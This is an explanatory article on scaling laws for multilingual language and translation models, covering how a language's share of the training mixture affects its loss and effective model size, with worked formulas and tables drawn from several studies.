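# Scaling laws for multilingual language models: how effective model size depends on a language's share of the training data

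## What is a scaling law, and what changes when a model learns several languages?

A scaling law for language models is an equation, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predicts how well a model will perform from its size and the amount of text it trains on. Developers use these laws to plan large runs, which they can usually afford only once. The best-known laws describe models trained on a single body of text, mostly English, but most widely used models handle dozens or hundreds of languages. On a language with plenty of text, a model that learns many languages usually does worse than a model of the same size that learns only that one. Multilingual scaling laws are meant to predict how much worse, mainly from each language's share of the training text.

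### The standard law

Language models process text as tokens, such as short words, pieces of longer words, and punctuation marks. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Cross-entropy loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over text kept out of training. For a single token, the loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half, 1.39 if it was one quarter, and 0 if it was one, so a lower loss means better predictions.

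Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on between 5 and 500 billion tokens. They described the final losses with one formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Researchers call it the Chinchilla law, after the 70-billion-parameter model that the team built to test its conclusions. E is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would have because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss of a perfectly trained model that has only N parameters. The third is the extra loss from training for a finite number of steps on a finite sample of text. A, B, α and β are fitted constants.

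The constants first published were somewhat off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a figure, refitted the formula and traced the trouble to two faults. The original fitting routine had stopped too early, and the paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which by itself inflates the third term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Their corrected version reads:

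L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, close to the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter that the corrected fit recommends, the second and third terms are each about 0.36. Adding the constant first term, 1.82, gives a total of 2.53. Doubling the parameters reduces only the second term, to 0.28, and doubling the tokens reduces only the third, also to 0.28. Each further doubling reduces the corresponding term by the same fraction, a little over a fifth.

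These numbers are useful mainly for illustration outside the original setting. They depend on the corpus and on how the text was split into tokens, and the constant 2085.43 has a standard error of about 1,293. The formula also assumes that the model is trained on new text throughout. This is often nearly true for English, but when a language has little text on the web, that text runs out and training has to repeat it.

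### How developers divide the text

When a model trains on several languages, D no longer measures how much data it receives in any one of them. The target language is the language under study. Its share, p, is the fraction of training tokens that comes from it (in translation research, more often the fraction of sampled sentence pairs), and its own token count is D_t = p × D. The list of all the shares is the mixture. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) defines a mixture the same way, as a list of non-negative weights that add up to one, where each weight is the probability of drawing the next piece of text from that part of the corpus.

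Developers choose the mixture, and the simplest choice is the natural distribution, in which each language's share is proportional to the amount of text available. Uniform sampling gives every language the same share. Temperature sampling falls between the two. It raises each natural share to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one, so T = 1 gives the natural distribution and a very large T comes close to uniform.

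Suppose three imaginary languages have 90 billion, 9 billion and 1 billion tokens of text, and the developer can train on 50 billion in total. At T = 3.33 the exponent is 0.3, so the natural shares of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 become 0.969, 0.486 and 0.251. Dividing each by their sum, 1.706, gives the third row below.

| Rule | Large language | Middle language | Small language | Passes over the small language's text |
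|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural distribution (T = 1) | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.5 |
| Temperature 1.43 | 80.5% | 16.1% | 3.4% | 1.7 |
| Temperature 3.33 | 56.8% | 28.5% | 14.7% | 7.4 |
| Uniform | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 16.7 |

The last column shows the drawback of giving a small language a large share. The model must see the same text many times, and it learns less from repeated text and is more likely to memorise it. *UniMax* (Chung, Constant and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposed sampling languages as evenly as possible while capping the number of passes over each language's corpus.

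The two temperatures in the table are the common ones. Chen and colleagues list 1.43 for mBERT, an early multilingual model from Google, and 3.33 for the later XLM-R and mT5. The recent mmBERT moves from 1.43 through 2.00 to 3.33 during training. Other models barely flatten the distribution. For a corpus of Southeast Asian languages and English, *Equity with Efficiency* (2026) reports that natural sampling would have made English 94.3% of the text. It uses a temperature of 1.21 to lower that share to 89.7% and match the English proportion in Meta's Llama 2.

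Giving one language a larger share of the training data leaves a smaller share for the others, and this changes the loss on each language. In an experiment in *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025), the sampling temperature was increased from 1.43 to 3.33, which shifts share toward low-resource languages. Perplexity (the exponential of the loss) rose from 7.47 to 8.42 on one high-resource language and fell from 3.55 to 3.22 on a low-resource one. The loss therefore rose by 0.12 on the first and fell by 0.10 on the second.

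### How the problem was noticed

Researchers first ran into this trade-off in machine translation. *Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation in the Wild* (Arivazhagan, Bapna and colleagues, 2019) describes a single model, built by a team at Google, that translates between English and 102 other languages. The team had 25 billion sentence pairs, ranging from about 35,000 for the language pair with the least data to 2 billion for the one with the most. For comparison, they also trained a separate model for every language pair. The scores below are for translation out of English. They are in BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, and higher is better.

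| Model | 25 languages with most data | 52 in the middle | 25 with least data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each pair | 29.34 | 17.50 | 11.72 |
| One model, T = 1 | 28.63 | 15.11 | 6.24 |
| One model, T = 5 | 28.03 | 16.91 | 12.75 |
| One model, T = 100 | 27.20 | 16.84 | 12.87 |

Under the natural distribution, the languages with the least data lost nearly half their score compared with separate models. Flatter sampling raised their scores above those of their separate models but lowered the scores of the languages with the most data. Translation into English showed the same pattern with larger changes. At T = 5, the group with the least data gained more than 5 points over its separate models, while the group with the most data lost almost 4.

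The team suspected that the model lacked capacity, meaning how much a model of a given size can learn however long it trains. When they trained on 10, 25, 50 and then all 102 languages, scores on the ten languages common to every run fell as the number of languages grew. A deeper model with 1.3 billion parameters, up from 400 million, brought the richest group's score for translation out of English back up to 29.46, just above that of its separate models. Those separate models had only about 375 million parameters, though, so a much bigger shared model can match small specialised ones, but sharing may still lower scores when the models are the same size.

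A few months later, Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues at Facebook AI named the problem in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019), which introduced XLM-R, a model that learns by filling in masked words in text from 100 languages. Before building it, they pretrained models on 7, 15, 30, 60 and 100 languages in smaller trials, keeping the architecture and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens fixed. Every set included the same seven languages (English, French, German, Russian, Chinese, Swahili and Urdu). They tested the models on XNLI, in which a model must classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

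Accuracy rose between 7 and 15 languages, most of all for Swahili and Urdu, and then fell for every language. With Wikipedia as the training text, overall accuracy was 71.8% for the 7-language model and 67.7% for the 100-language one. Models trained on the much larger CommonCrawl web corpus followed the same trend. Conneau and colleagues called this pattern the curse of multilinguality. At a fixed model size, adding languages improves performance up to a point and then makes it worse.

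The early rise came from transfer, the improvement in one language that comes from training on another. Even before the overall decline began, training on seven languages helped Urdu but hurt English. On Wikipedia text, the 7-language model scored 82.3% in English, while a model trained only on English scored 84.5%. In Urdu, the 7-language model scored 62.3% and the Urdu-only model 57.3%. In Swahili, the multilingual and single-language models scored about the same.

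Increasing the model's size helped here too. When the group widened the network as they added languages, the 30-language model matched the original 7-language one, but the 100-language model, which was wider still, did not. They attributed this to the vocabulary, since the same 150,000 tokens now had to cover a hundred languages. In a separate trial that made this explanation plausible, enlarging the vocabulary from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens while holding the total number of parameters constant raised accuracy by 2.8 points.

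### Too little text or too little model?

These experiments showed that something goes wrong when languages are added, but they are much less clear about the cause. Each added language reduced the share of those already in the mixture, and unless training gets longer, a smaller share also means fewer tokens. If the total number of tokens is fixed and a language goes from 50% of the mixture to 5%, the model trains on a tenth as much text in that language.

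Under the standard law, losing training text and losing model capacity can raise the loss by similar amounts. In the earlier example of a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, cutting the target language from 50% to 5% of the training data reduces its own tokens from 10 billion to 1 billion. If only the missing text matters, the third term of the law rises from 0.46 to 1.06, an increase of 0.61. If text is no constraint and the language can instead use only its share of the parameters, that share falls from 500 million to 50 million, and the second term rises from 0.45 to 1.01, an increase of 0.56. These estimates are crude because they borrow constants from a different setting and ignore transfer between languages. But a researcher who measured a rise of about 0.6 could not tell from that number alone whether the language needed more text or a larger model.

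A third candidate is interference, in which training on one language worsens performance in another. Two languages may require different changes to the same parameters, even when both have enough text. Interference is hard to separate from lack of capacity, because such conflicts presumably do most damage in a model that is too small. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) studies models that turn informal spelling into standard spelling. At 12 languages, performance had fallen by about 40% when the pool of training text grew with each added language, and by about 52% when the total was capped. The 40% drop suggests that adding text does not prevent the decline, and the larger drop under the cap is what one would expect if having less text per language made it worse. According to the paper, its design cannot divide the rest of the decline among capacity, exposure and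 interference, and it uses "capacity" as a label for all of it.

A larger model can recover lost performance even if the original problem was too little text, because in the standard law a larger N lowers the loss whatever raised it. XLM-R's wider 30-language model might have been making up for missing text in this way. Comparing a multilingual model with a single-language model at each of several sizes helps separate the two causes. If the gap between them closes as both grow, the multilingual model was probably short of capacity.

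Because D_t = p × D, cutting a language's share of the data must change either its own token count or the total, so an experiment can hold only one of them fixed. Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, tried both on models with 1.1 billion parameters. When they fixed the total at 100 billion tokens, loss on the non-English languages held steady until English made up about 40% of the mixture, then rose. When they fixed the non-English text at 90 billion tokens and added English on top, that loss barely changed even when English reached 60%. In that range, then, the increase in loss in the first experiment came mostly from having less non-English text.

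The penalty can remain even when each language's token count is held constant. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (Dag, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained on 12 and on 200 languages after both had received the same amount of text in the original 12. In ordinary models with 93 to 590 million parameters, the loss on those 12 languages was on average 0.08 higher when the model was trained on 200. A shortage of text in the 12 languages cannot explain this difference. However, the amount of text from other languages may also differ between the two mixtures, so the paper describes the result as an effect of training on broader mixtures.

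The vocabulary and the amount of repetition also have to stay fixed. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) found that a model trained on one language needs more compute to reach a given loss if its vocabulary was built for many, so a comparison that changes the vocabulary and the mixture together attributes both effects to multilinguality. Repetition matters because training on a billion fresh tokens is very different from making ten passes over 100 million, even though D_t is the same. To measure interference, a researcher would also have to replace related accompanying languages with unrelated ones, while keeping the number of languages and all the shares unchanged.

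Researchers can also avoid the problem of missing text by using very large datasets. In *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, Fernandes, Ghorbani and colleagues (2023) gave each language pair at least 600 million sentences and trained their models almost until they stopped improving. Under those conditions, the third term of the standard law nearly disappears, and a language's share mainly affects how much of the model it can use. They expressed that amount as an effective number of parameters, which is the size of a model trained only on that language pair that would reach the same loss.

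## How much effective model size does a language keep at a given share?

Fernandes and colleagues trained over 200 translation models, most of them on two language pairs at once. One group of models translated from English into German and Chinese, another from English into German and French, and a third from German and Chinese into English. Here the share p, which the paper calls the weight, applies to a language pair such as English to German. The shares were 0, 5, 10, 30, 50, 70, 90, 95 and 100%. At 100%, a model is trained on only one pair, and its loss on that pair is the baseline for all the smaller shares.

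Drawing examples in these proportions is, on average, the same as minimising p times the loss on one pair plus (1 − p) times the loss on the other, so a pair's share determines how much its errors count in training. A small share can therefore raise a pair's loss even when both pairs have unlimited text. The team designed the experiments to measure that effect alone.

### Why the design isolates capacity

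Each translation pair out of English had 600 million sentences, and each pair into English had 1.2 billion. Models with fewer than 500 million parameters trained on 250 billion tokens (500,000 steps of 500,000 tokens each), and larger models trained on 500 billion (a million steps). That is enough text to make the data term of the standard law, B/D^β, negligible. So if German does worse at a 30% share than at 100%, the likely reason is that it shares the model's parameters with a second language.

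The model sizes in this section, which range from 19 million to 1.02 billion parameters, and the effective sizes exclude the embedding tables, which store one vector for each token in the vocabulary. All the models used the same multilingual vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. In the smallest model, the tables held 131 million parameters and the rest of the network held 19 million.

These translation models have two parts. An encoder processes the source sentence, and a decoder produces the translation one token at a time. Ghorbani, Firat and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation*, had already studied models trained on a single language pair. They found that the total number of parameters does not by itself predict the loss, because enlarging the decoder and enlarging the encoder have different effects. Their law has a separate power for each part, where N_e and N_d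 are the parameters of the encoder and the decoder:

L = b × N_e^(−α_e) × N_d^(−α_d) + L∞

L∞ is the irreducible loss. If both parts grow in proportion, N_e and N_d are fixed fractions of N, and those fractions can be absorbed into the constant b. The law then reduces to

L = b × N^(−α) + L∞, with α = α_e + α_d

Fernandes and colleagues enlarged the encoder and the decoder together. Otherwise, two models with the same N could have had different losses, and a single number for effective size would have meant little.

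### From loss curves to an effective size

The team first fitted a separate curve for each language pair at each share:

L(N; p) = b_p × N^(−α_p) + L∞_p

Here all three constants can change with the share, so eight shares above zero give 24 fitted numbers per language pair. To estimate the uncertainty in these numbers, the team added random noise of about 1% to the measured losses and refitted the curves. The estimates of α at different shares were all within two standard deviations of one another, and so were the estimates of the irreducible loss. Only b_p changed a lot, rising as the share fell.

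They then fitted a simpler law, with one α and one L∞ for all the shares of a pair. It has 10 fitted numbers instead of 24, but it still closely matched the measured losses, both on web text like the training data and on a separate set of news articles. The scaling exponent therefore did not change with the mixture, and doubling the model multiplied the reducible loss by 2^(−α) at every share. If α were 0.3, for example, the reducible loss would fall by 19% whether German made up 10% of the training examples or 90%.

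This regularity is what makes it possible to express a share as a model size. Take a model with N parameters that trained on English to German at share p. Its effective size for that pair, N_eff, is the size of a model trained only on English to German that reaches the same loss. Setting the two losses equal gives

b_p × N^(−α) + L∞ = b_1 × N_eff^(−α) + L∞

where b_1 is the constant at a share of 100%. The irreducible loss cancels. Dividing by b_1 leaves

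N_eff^(−α) = (b_p / b_1) × N^(−α)

and raising both sides to the power −1/α gives

N_eff = (b_1 / b_p)^(1/α) × N

The effective fraction is the ratio of the two sizes:

f(p) = N_eff / N = (b_1 / b_p)^(1/α)

N no longer appears on the right-hand side, so under this law the effective fraction is the same for small and large models. Suppose again that α is 0.3, and that cutting a pair's share multiplies b by 1.5. Then f(p) is (1/1.5)^(3.33), or 0.26, so the multilingual model does as well on that pair as a dedicated model about a quarter of its size.

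Effective size describes the loss, so no particular quarter of the parameters has to be used only for German. The two pairs can share parameters, so their effective sizes can add up to more than N.

### Predicting shares that nobody has tried

The calculation so far gives f(p) only at the shares used in the experiments. To cover the shares in between, the team fitted a smooth curve with three constants:

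f(p) = p + c1 × p^c2 × (1 − p)^c3

The first term is a neutral split, in which a pair with 30% of the examples gets the equivalent of 30% of the model. The second term is the surplus over that split. With positive constants, the surplus is zero at p = 0 and p = 1, as it should be, because a pair that never appears in training gets none of the model and a pair that trains alone gets all of it.

Substituting this curve into the law for a single pair gives the loss at any share and any size:

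L(N; p) = b_1 × (f(p) × N)^(−α) + L∞

A developer can find b_1, α and L∞ from models trained on one language pair, then estimate f(p) from a few runs that mix two pairs. The formula then predicts how much one pair improves and the other worsens as their shares of the training data change. For English into German and Chinese, the predictions were close to the measured losses at every model size. The predictions were also informative about translation quality, since ChrF, a score based on the overlap of short character sequences with a reference translation, rose almost in a straight line as the loss fell.

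That last result depends on the test text, however. Ghorbani and colleagues found that BLEU scores improved as the loss fell when the target side of the test set was original writing. When the target side was itself a translation, BLEU stopped improving beyond a certain point even though the loss kept falling. A larger effective size therefore does not necessarily produce better translations on every test.

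Developers who can afford only a few mixed runs can use a straight line with one constant:

f(p) = 1 − c1 × (1 − p)

With c1 = 1, this formula gives the neutral split, and with a smaller c1, each pair keeps more than its proportion. Fernandes and colleagues found that even this rough version predicted the trade-off well. It fails as a pair's proportion approaches zero, because with c1 below 1 it gives a positive effective size to a pair that never appears in training.

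### What a pair keeps at 5%

When the models translated out of English, f(p) stayed close to p over most of the range, so a model of size N with half its examples in German did about as well on German as a dedicated model of size N/2. Smaller shares did better than proportional. With 5% of the examples, German had more than three times the effective size that a proportional split would give it, and more than six times for translation into English.

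The two statements about translation out of English are consistent. At a 5% share, f(p) is a little over 0.15, which is about three times the neutral value of 0.05 but only about 10 percentage points above it. This is a large difference for that language pair, though it appears as a slight bulge on a graph running from 0 to 1.

The table applies these fractions to a model with 1 billion parameters. The last column gives how large a model with the same 5% share must be to match a dedicated model of 1 billion. Its effective size has to reach 1 billion, so the required size is 1 billion divided by f(p).

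| Pair with a 5% share | Effective fraction | Effective size of a 1-billion model | Size needed to match a dedicated 1-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral split | 0.05 | 50 million | 20 billion |
| Out of English | over 0.15 | over 150 million | under 6.7 billion |
| Into English | over 0.30 | over 300 million | under 3.3 billion |

The loss changes less than these sizes do. By the formula above, the reducible loss is f(p)^(−α) times that of a dedicated model of the same size. With α at 0.3, it would be at most 1.8 times as high for translation out of English and 1.4 times as high for translation into English, compared with 2.5 times as high under a neutral split. Because the exponent is small, a moderate difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in size, so recovering lost performance by enlarging the model takes a large increase in size.

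The sizes in the last column are larger than any model in the experiments, which stopped at about 1 billion parameters. A comparison within that range is safer. For translation out of English, a model with 5% German in its training data needs fewer than 670 million parameters to match a dedicated model of 100 million.

The alternative is to raise the pair's share of the training data. For translation out of English, f(p) is roughly 0.3 at a 30% share, so a 1-billion-parameter model trained with 30% German has an effective size of about 300 million parameters for that pair. At a 5% share, reaching the same effective size takes a model of up to 2 billion parameters. Raising the share keeps the model small, but it cuts the other pair's share from 95% to 70% and reduces that pair's effective size by about a quarter.

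The sum of the effective fractions shows how many parameters a shared model saves. When two language pairs out of English have equal shares, each fraction is about 0.5, so one model with 1 billion parameters matches two dedicated models of 500 million and saves nothing. At shares of 5% and 95%, the sum is about 1.1. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that the saving could be much larger in a model with many small shares. If f(p) were still 0.15 with twenty pairs at 5% each, one model with 1 billion parameters would match twenty dedicated models of 150 million, or 3 billion parameters in all. But the 0.15 comes from experiments in which a single other pair made up the remaining 95%, and the fraction might be lower when nineteen different languages share that 95%.

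The relatedness of the languages made no visible difference. The effective fractions for English into German and French were not significantly different from those for English into German and Chinese. Many translation researchers had expected German to benefit more from French than from Chinese, believing that related languages let a model reuse more of its parameters. This is only one comparison, between three languages with abundant text, so a closer pair, such as Spanish and Portuguese, might behave differently. Relatedness does seem to matter when text is scarce. Meng and Monz (2024), in *Disentangling the Roles of Target-Side Transfer and Regularization in Multilingual Machine Translation*, found that related output languages helped most when the main pair had only 100,000 or a million sentence pairs.

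### Where the surplus comes from

Part of the surplus at small shares could arise even if the languages had nothing in common. In *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, Dai and Zheng (2026) treat a model as able to learn a limited number of skills. Each kind of text needs its own skills, some common and some rare. Training lowers the total loss most by adding the skills that are needed most often, weighted by each text's share. The common skills of a small-share language therefore take priority over the rarest skills of a large-share language. If all the languages have a similar exponent α, each receives capacity proportional to p^(1/(1+α)) instead of to its share p.

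With α at 0.3, a pair at 50% would get half the capacity and a pair at 5% would get 9.4%, nearly twice its proportion. That resembles the measured pattern for translation out of English, where f(p) is close to p in the middle and above it at the low end. But for this mechanism alone to give the 5% pair three times its proportion, α would have to be about 0.7. Six times would need an α of about 2.5, far above the exponents of about 0.35 in the Chinchilla law. Competition for capacity may therefore explain much of the surplus out of English, but into English the two pairs must also be sharing some parameters.

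Dai and Zheng developed the theory for kinds of text such as code and encyclopedia articles, and tested it on 64 models with 1 billion parameters, trained on different mixtures of 17 kinds of text. The version with competition alone predicted the losses with an average error of 2.1%, compared with 2.2% for the best earlier formula, which has many more constants. They also assume that every kind of text shares a core of basic skills. If that core had a fixed size, it would make up a smaller fraction of a larger model, so the surplus it provides would shrink as N grew. The translation experiments showed no clear decline in this surplus between 19 million and 1 billion parameters.

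Arivazhagan and colleagues had earlier found that multilingual training helps translation into English more than translation out of it. They trained one multilingual model for each direction and compared both with separate models on the 25 languages with the least data. The model into English scored 30.56 BLEU, against 21.63 for the separate models, while the model out of English scored 12.98, against 11.72. They pointed out that every pair translating into English trains the decoder further in producing English, whereas translation out of English is a new task for each language. *Breaking Down Multilingual Machine Translation* (2021) similarly notes that when translating out of English, the pairs pool their data in the encoder, but the decoder has to produce many kinds of output.

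The gain more likely comes from sharing parameters than from extra English data, because one English decoder can serve both pairs. Extra English is a good explanation when training data is scarce, but Fernandes and colleagues had 1.2 billion sentences for each pair into English, so more would have added little.

The law for a single pair makes that explanation fairly plausible. Ghorbani and colleagues found a larger exponent for the decoder than for the encoder on all their test sets, so decoder size matters more. Suppose two pairs share one part of the model completely and divide the other part in proportion to their shares. Then f(p) equals p raised to the divided part's fraction of the total exponent. For translation into English, the divided part is the encoder, which has less than half of the total exponent, so f(p) at a 5% share should be above 0.22. For translation out of English,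 the divided part is the decoder, so f(p) should be below 0.22. The reported values are consistent with this, at over 0.30 into English and a little over 0.15 out of English. The calculation fails at larger shares, though. An exponent that gives 0.15 at 5% gives about 0.65 at 50%, but the measured value out of English is about 0.5.

Fernandes and colleagues do not establish what causes the advantage. English might be special as an output language, or encoders might generally be easier to share than decoders. Training models to translate from several languages into German or Chinese would help distinguish these explanations, because the advantage should persist if it comes from sharing the encoder.

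### How well the result holds up

The figures for a 5% share are the most interesting but the least certain. At shares below 10%, a million training steps did not complete a single pass over the pair's text, and the largest models were still improving when training stopped. Their losses did not fit the scaling law, so the team fitted a power law to each of these training runs and used the loss it predicted at 2.5 million steps. This correction affected only two models in each set of experiments, but they were the largest models at the smallest share, and both the exponent and the effective fraction at 5% depend on them.

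A small error in the extrapolation produces a larger error in effective size. With α at 0.3, if the reducible loss is 5% higher than predicted, a model's effective size is 15% lower, falling from 150 million parameters to about 128 million. A developer who stops training after a million steps will also get less than the published fraction, because the correction describes a model that has trained for longer.

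Chance variation between runs has a similar effect. Ghorbani and colleagues repeated some of their training runs with different random seeds, and the final losses typically varied by about 0.003. If the reducible loss is 0.3, this 1% error changes the effective size by about 3%. If the reducible loss is only 0.05, the same variation changes the effective size by nearly a fifth. Effective size is therefore hardest to measure when a model is close to its irreducible loss.

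There is even less evidence for translation into English. The team trained fewer model sizes in that direction and gave no uncertainty ranges for the fitted constants, because the ranges would have been unreliable. The difference between the two directions is probably real, given its size, but the factor of six is approximate.

Another limitation is that nearly all the models had two language pairs. In one experiment, models translated from English into three languages: German, French and Chinese. Laws fitted to the two-pair models predicted the losses of these models well. This suggests that the total share of the other languages matters more than how many there are, though a test with three languages is limited evidence about models with a hundred.

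It is also uncertain how well the law extends to larger models. Caillaut, Qader and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws of Decoder-Only Models on the Multilingual Machine Translation Task*, trained decoder-only translation models with up to 7 billion parameters. A similar scaling law described their losses, but its predictions were less reliable for the largest models and for other distributions of data, which is a reason to be careful with the multi-billion sizes in the table above.

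The conclusion that f(p) does not depend on model size relies on two assumptions, and small departures from either would be hard to notice in these data. One is that the scaling exponent is the same at every share. If it were α_p at share p and α_1 at a share of 100%, f(p) would change with model size N in proportion to N^(α_p/α_1 − 1). An exponent 10% lower at small shares would reduce f(p) by about a third between the smallest and the largest model in the experiments.

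Later work on other kinds of mixture mostly supports a constant exponent. In *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025) fitted laws to models trained on mixtures of text, captioned images, or both. Letting the exponents vary with the mixture changed the average prediction error very little, from 1.30% to 1.21% for text models and from 0.58% to 0.60% for models of text and images. Longpre and colleagues also keep the exponent fixed in their pretraining law, regardless of the number of languages.

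Dag and colleagues let the exponent of model size change with the number of languages and added a term that links the value of extra text to model size. Together, these changes reduced their average prediction error from 0.051 to 0.037, but the comparison does not isolate the exponent's effect. On a larger model outside the original experiments, the same two changes increased the error from 0.28 to 0.32 unless the team also accounted for repeated text. They trained models on up to 200 languages, some with very little text, so the result does not directly contradict the translation experiments. However, a constant exponent may not be the best description when training combines many languages with limited data.

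The other assumption is that the irreducible loss is the same at every share. In the law of Shukor and colleagues, however, the irreducible loss depends partly on the mixture, and increasing model size does not remove that part. If this were true of languages, even an infinitely large multilingual model would only match a dedicated model of some finite size, and f(p) would fall towards zero as N grew.

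A language's share of the training data may matter less in translation than in general pretraining. A model trained on mixed text has to infer what kind of text it is processing, and its first guesses depend on how common each kind was in training. The models that translate out of English receive a marker naming the output language, and those that translate into English can recognise the language of the source sentence. A large enough model could therefore treat each language pair as a separate task, and the share might not affect its final loss. General pretraining usually provides no such marker, so *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models* (He, Benhaim and colleagues, 2024), which covers that setting, has to establish the effect of the share separately.

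All the language pairs in the translation experiments were also rich in data, so f(p) measures how well a language does when it has a small share of the training but as much text as it needs. Most languages with small shares have little text. For them, the same reduction in share could hurt performance more, or transfer from other languages could offset some of the loss.

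## Does the translation result hold when a language also lacks data?

In the data-rich experiments of Fernandes and colleagues, giving a language pair a larger share of the training data lowered its loss, and a shared model generally did worse on each pair than a dedicated model of the same size. But when a pair has only a few hundred thousand sentences, increasing its share beyond some point makes the translations worse, and a shared model can do far better than a dedicated one.

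### Which factors matter

Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2022), in *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*, trained models to translate between English and 15 other languages. The training sets ranged from 156,000 sentence pairs for Gujarati to 51.8 million for Czech, and the models from 11 million to 704 million parameters without embeddings. For each language pair, the team compared a shared model with a dedicated model of the same size:

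(L_dedicated − L_shared) / L_dedicated

A negative value means that interference outweighs transfer, and a positive value means the reverse.

The experiments varied five factors: model size, the amount of text in the target language, that language's share of the training data, the number of other languages, and how closely related the languages were. The last two mattered little. To test relatedness, the experiments combined Spanish with French, Czech, Russian or Chinese, with 15.2 million sentence pairs in the second language each time. With only 118,000 Spanish pairs, French helped somewhat more than Chinese if the model was large enough. With 15.2 million Spanish pairs, the differences between second languages shrank at every model size. Spreading a fixed amount of other text over 14 languages instead of one helped slightly when the target language had little text, and hardly at all otherwise.

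The other three factors interact. When 15.2 million Spanish pairs made up 20% of the data, interference with Spanish was severe in models with 11 and 44 million parameters and absent at 176 million. At 704 million, the other languages improved results for Spanish. With a quarter of the Spanish text and a share of only 3%, the largest model's loss was more than 10% below that of its dedicated counterpart. The share at which Spanish broke even seemed to depend on the ratio of parameters to Spanish text. It was the same for a 176-million-parameter model with 15.2 million pairs as for a 44-million-parameter model with 3.8 million pairs, both of which had about 12 parameters per pair. For translation into English, interference appeared only in the smallest model.

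Many developers had adopted a sampling temperature of 5 from Arivazhagan and colleagues. Shaham and colleagues tried temperatures from 1 to 5 and found that 5 was often too high. The table gives their BLEU scores for English into Hindi, which had 306,000 sentence pairs. The percentages are Hindi's share at each temperature, calculated from the sizes of the training sets.

| Parameters | Dedicated model | T = 1 (0.16%) | T = 2 (1.4%) | T = 5 (4.0%) |
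|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 million | 6.5 | 4.8 | 9.1 | 11.9 |
| 44 million | 4.8 | 7.9 | 14.1 | 15.4 |
| 176 million | 4.0 | 12.4 | 15.9 | 14.6 |
| 704 million | 3.8 | 14.4 | 14.2 | 13.6 |

The two smaller models needed the larger share of Hindi, but the largest did best with almost none. Gujarati, however, still gained from a higher temperature at 704 million parameters. For French, which has 41 million sentence pairs, raising T from 1 to 5 lowered the largest model's score by 1.8 points. At T = 1, that model beat the dedicated models of its size on all 15 languages, so much of the interference in earlier studies may have come from small models and badly chosen temperatures. But the benchmark has fewer than 200 million sentence pairs, and Shaham and colleagues leave open how large a model would have to be for billions of pairs.

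### Why a larger share can hurt

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *On the Pareto Front of Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, studied the trade-off between languages directly. A Pareto front is a set of models in which none can improve on one language without getting worse on another. When two language pairs both have plenty of data, changing their shares of training moves a model along such a front. The team then cut the English-to-Chinese data from 10 million sentence pairs to 260,000. Translation into Chinese improved as its share rose from 10% to 20%, then gradually got worse as the share rose to 90%. Between roughly 40% and 90%, lowering the Chinese share helped both languages, so those models were not on a Pareto front.

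The likely cause is overfitting, in which a model learns its training sentences too closely and does worse on new ones. The smallest models trained on up to 2 billion tokens. If a sentence averages 30 tokens, a 50% share means up to about 130 passes over 260,000 pairs. Increasing the share still gives the language more of the model's capacity, but it also repeats the same sentences more often.

Their Double Power Law has one term for each effect. Writing U for the number of distinct sentence pairs, in millions, the fitted version for a model with 64 million parameters is:

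L = (0.07 × p)^(−0.20) + (U^(−0.33) − 0.50) × (1.18 × p)^1.21 + M

The first term is the effective-size law in another form. If model size is fixed and f(p) is proportional to p, the reducible loss is a constant times p^(−α), and the 0.07 absorbs that constant. The second term is the loss added by overfitting. It grows with the share, and its multiplier shrinks as the language has more text, from 1.06 at 260,000 pairs to 0.10 at 4.6 million and slightly below zero at 10 million. M is a constant for each language pair. Chen and colleagues found that changing the language altered only M, which is consistent with the small effect of language relatedness in the other studies.

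The next table works out the law for two amounts of text, leaving out M.

| Share | Capacity term | Overfitting term, 260,000 pairs | Sum | Overfitting term, 10 million pairs | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.70 | 0.08 | 2.78 | 0.00 | 2.70 |
| 34% | 2.11 | 0.35 | 2.46 | −0.01 | 2.10 |
| 90% | 1.74 | 1.14 | 2.88 | −0.03 | 1.70 |

The calculated loss is lowest at a share of about 34% with 260,000 pairs and 58% with a million. Above about 2.6 million pairs, a larger share always lowers the loss. These figures are approximate, since the measured scores for Chinese began to fall after its share passed 20%.

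They also depend on the length of training, which the formula leaves out. In Shaham and colleagues' experiments, the largest model did worse on Hindi at a 4% share than at 0.16%, even though 4% is far below 34%. But those models trained on up to 26 billion tokens, so 4% was about a billion tokens of Hindi, more than a 34% share supplied in the smaller study. The drop probably depends on the number of passes over the data, which the share tracks well only when the training length is fixed. Chen and colleagues likewise recommend reusing their constants only with the same model and training settings.

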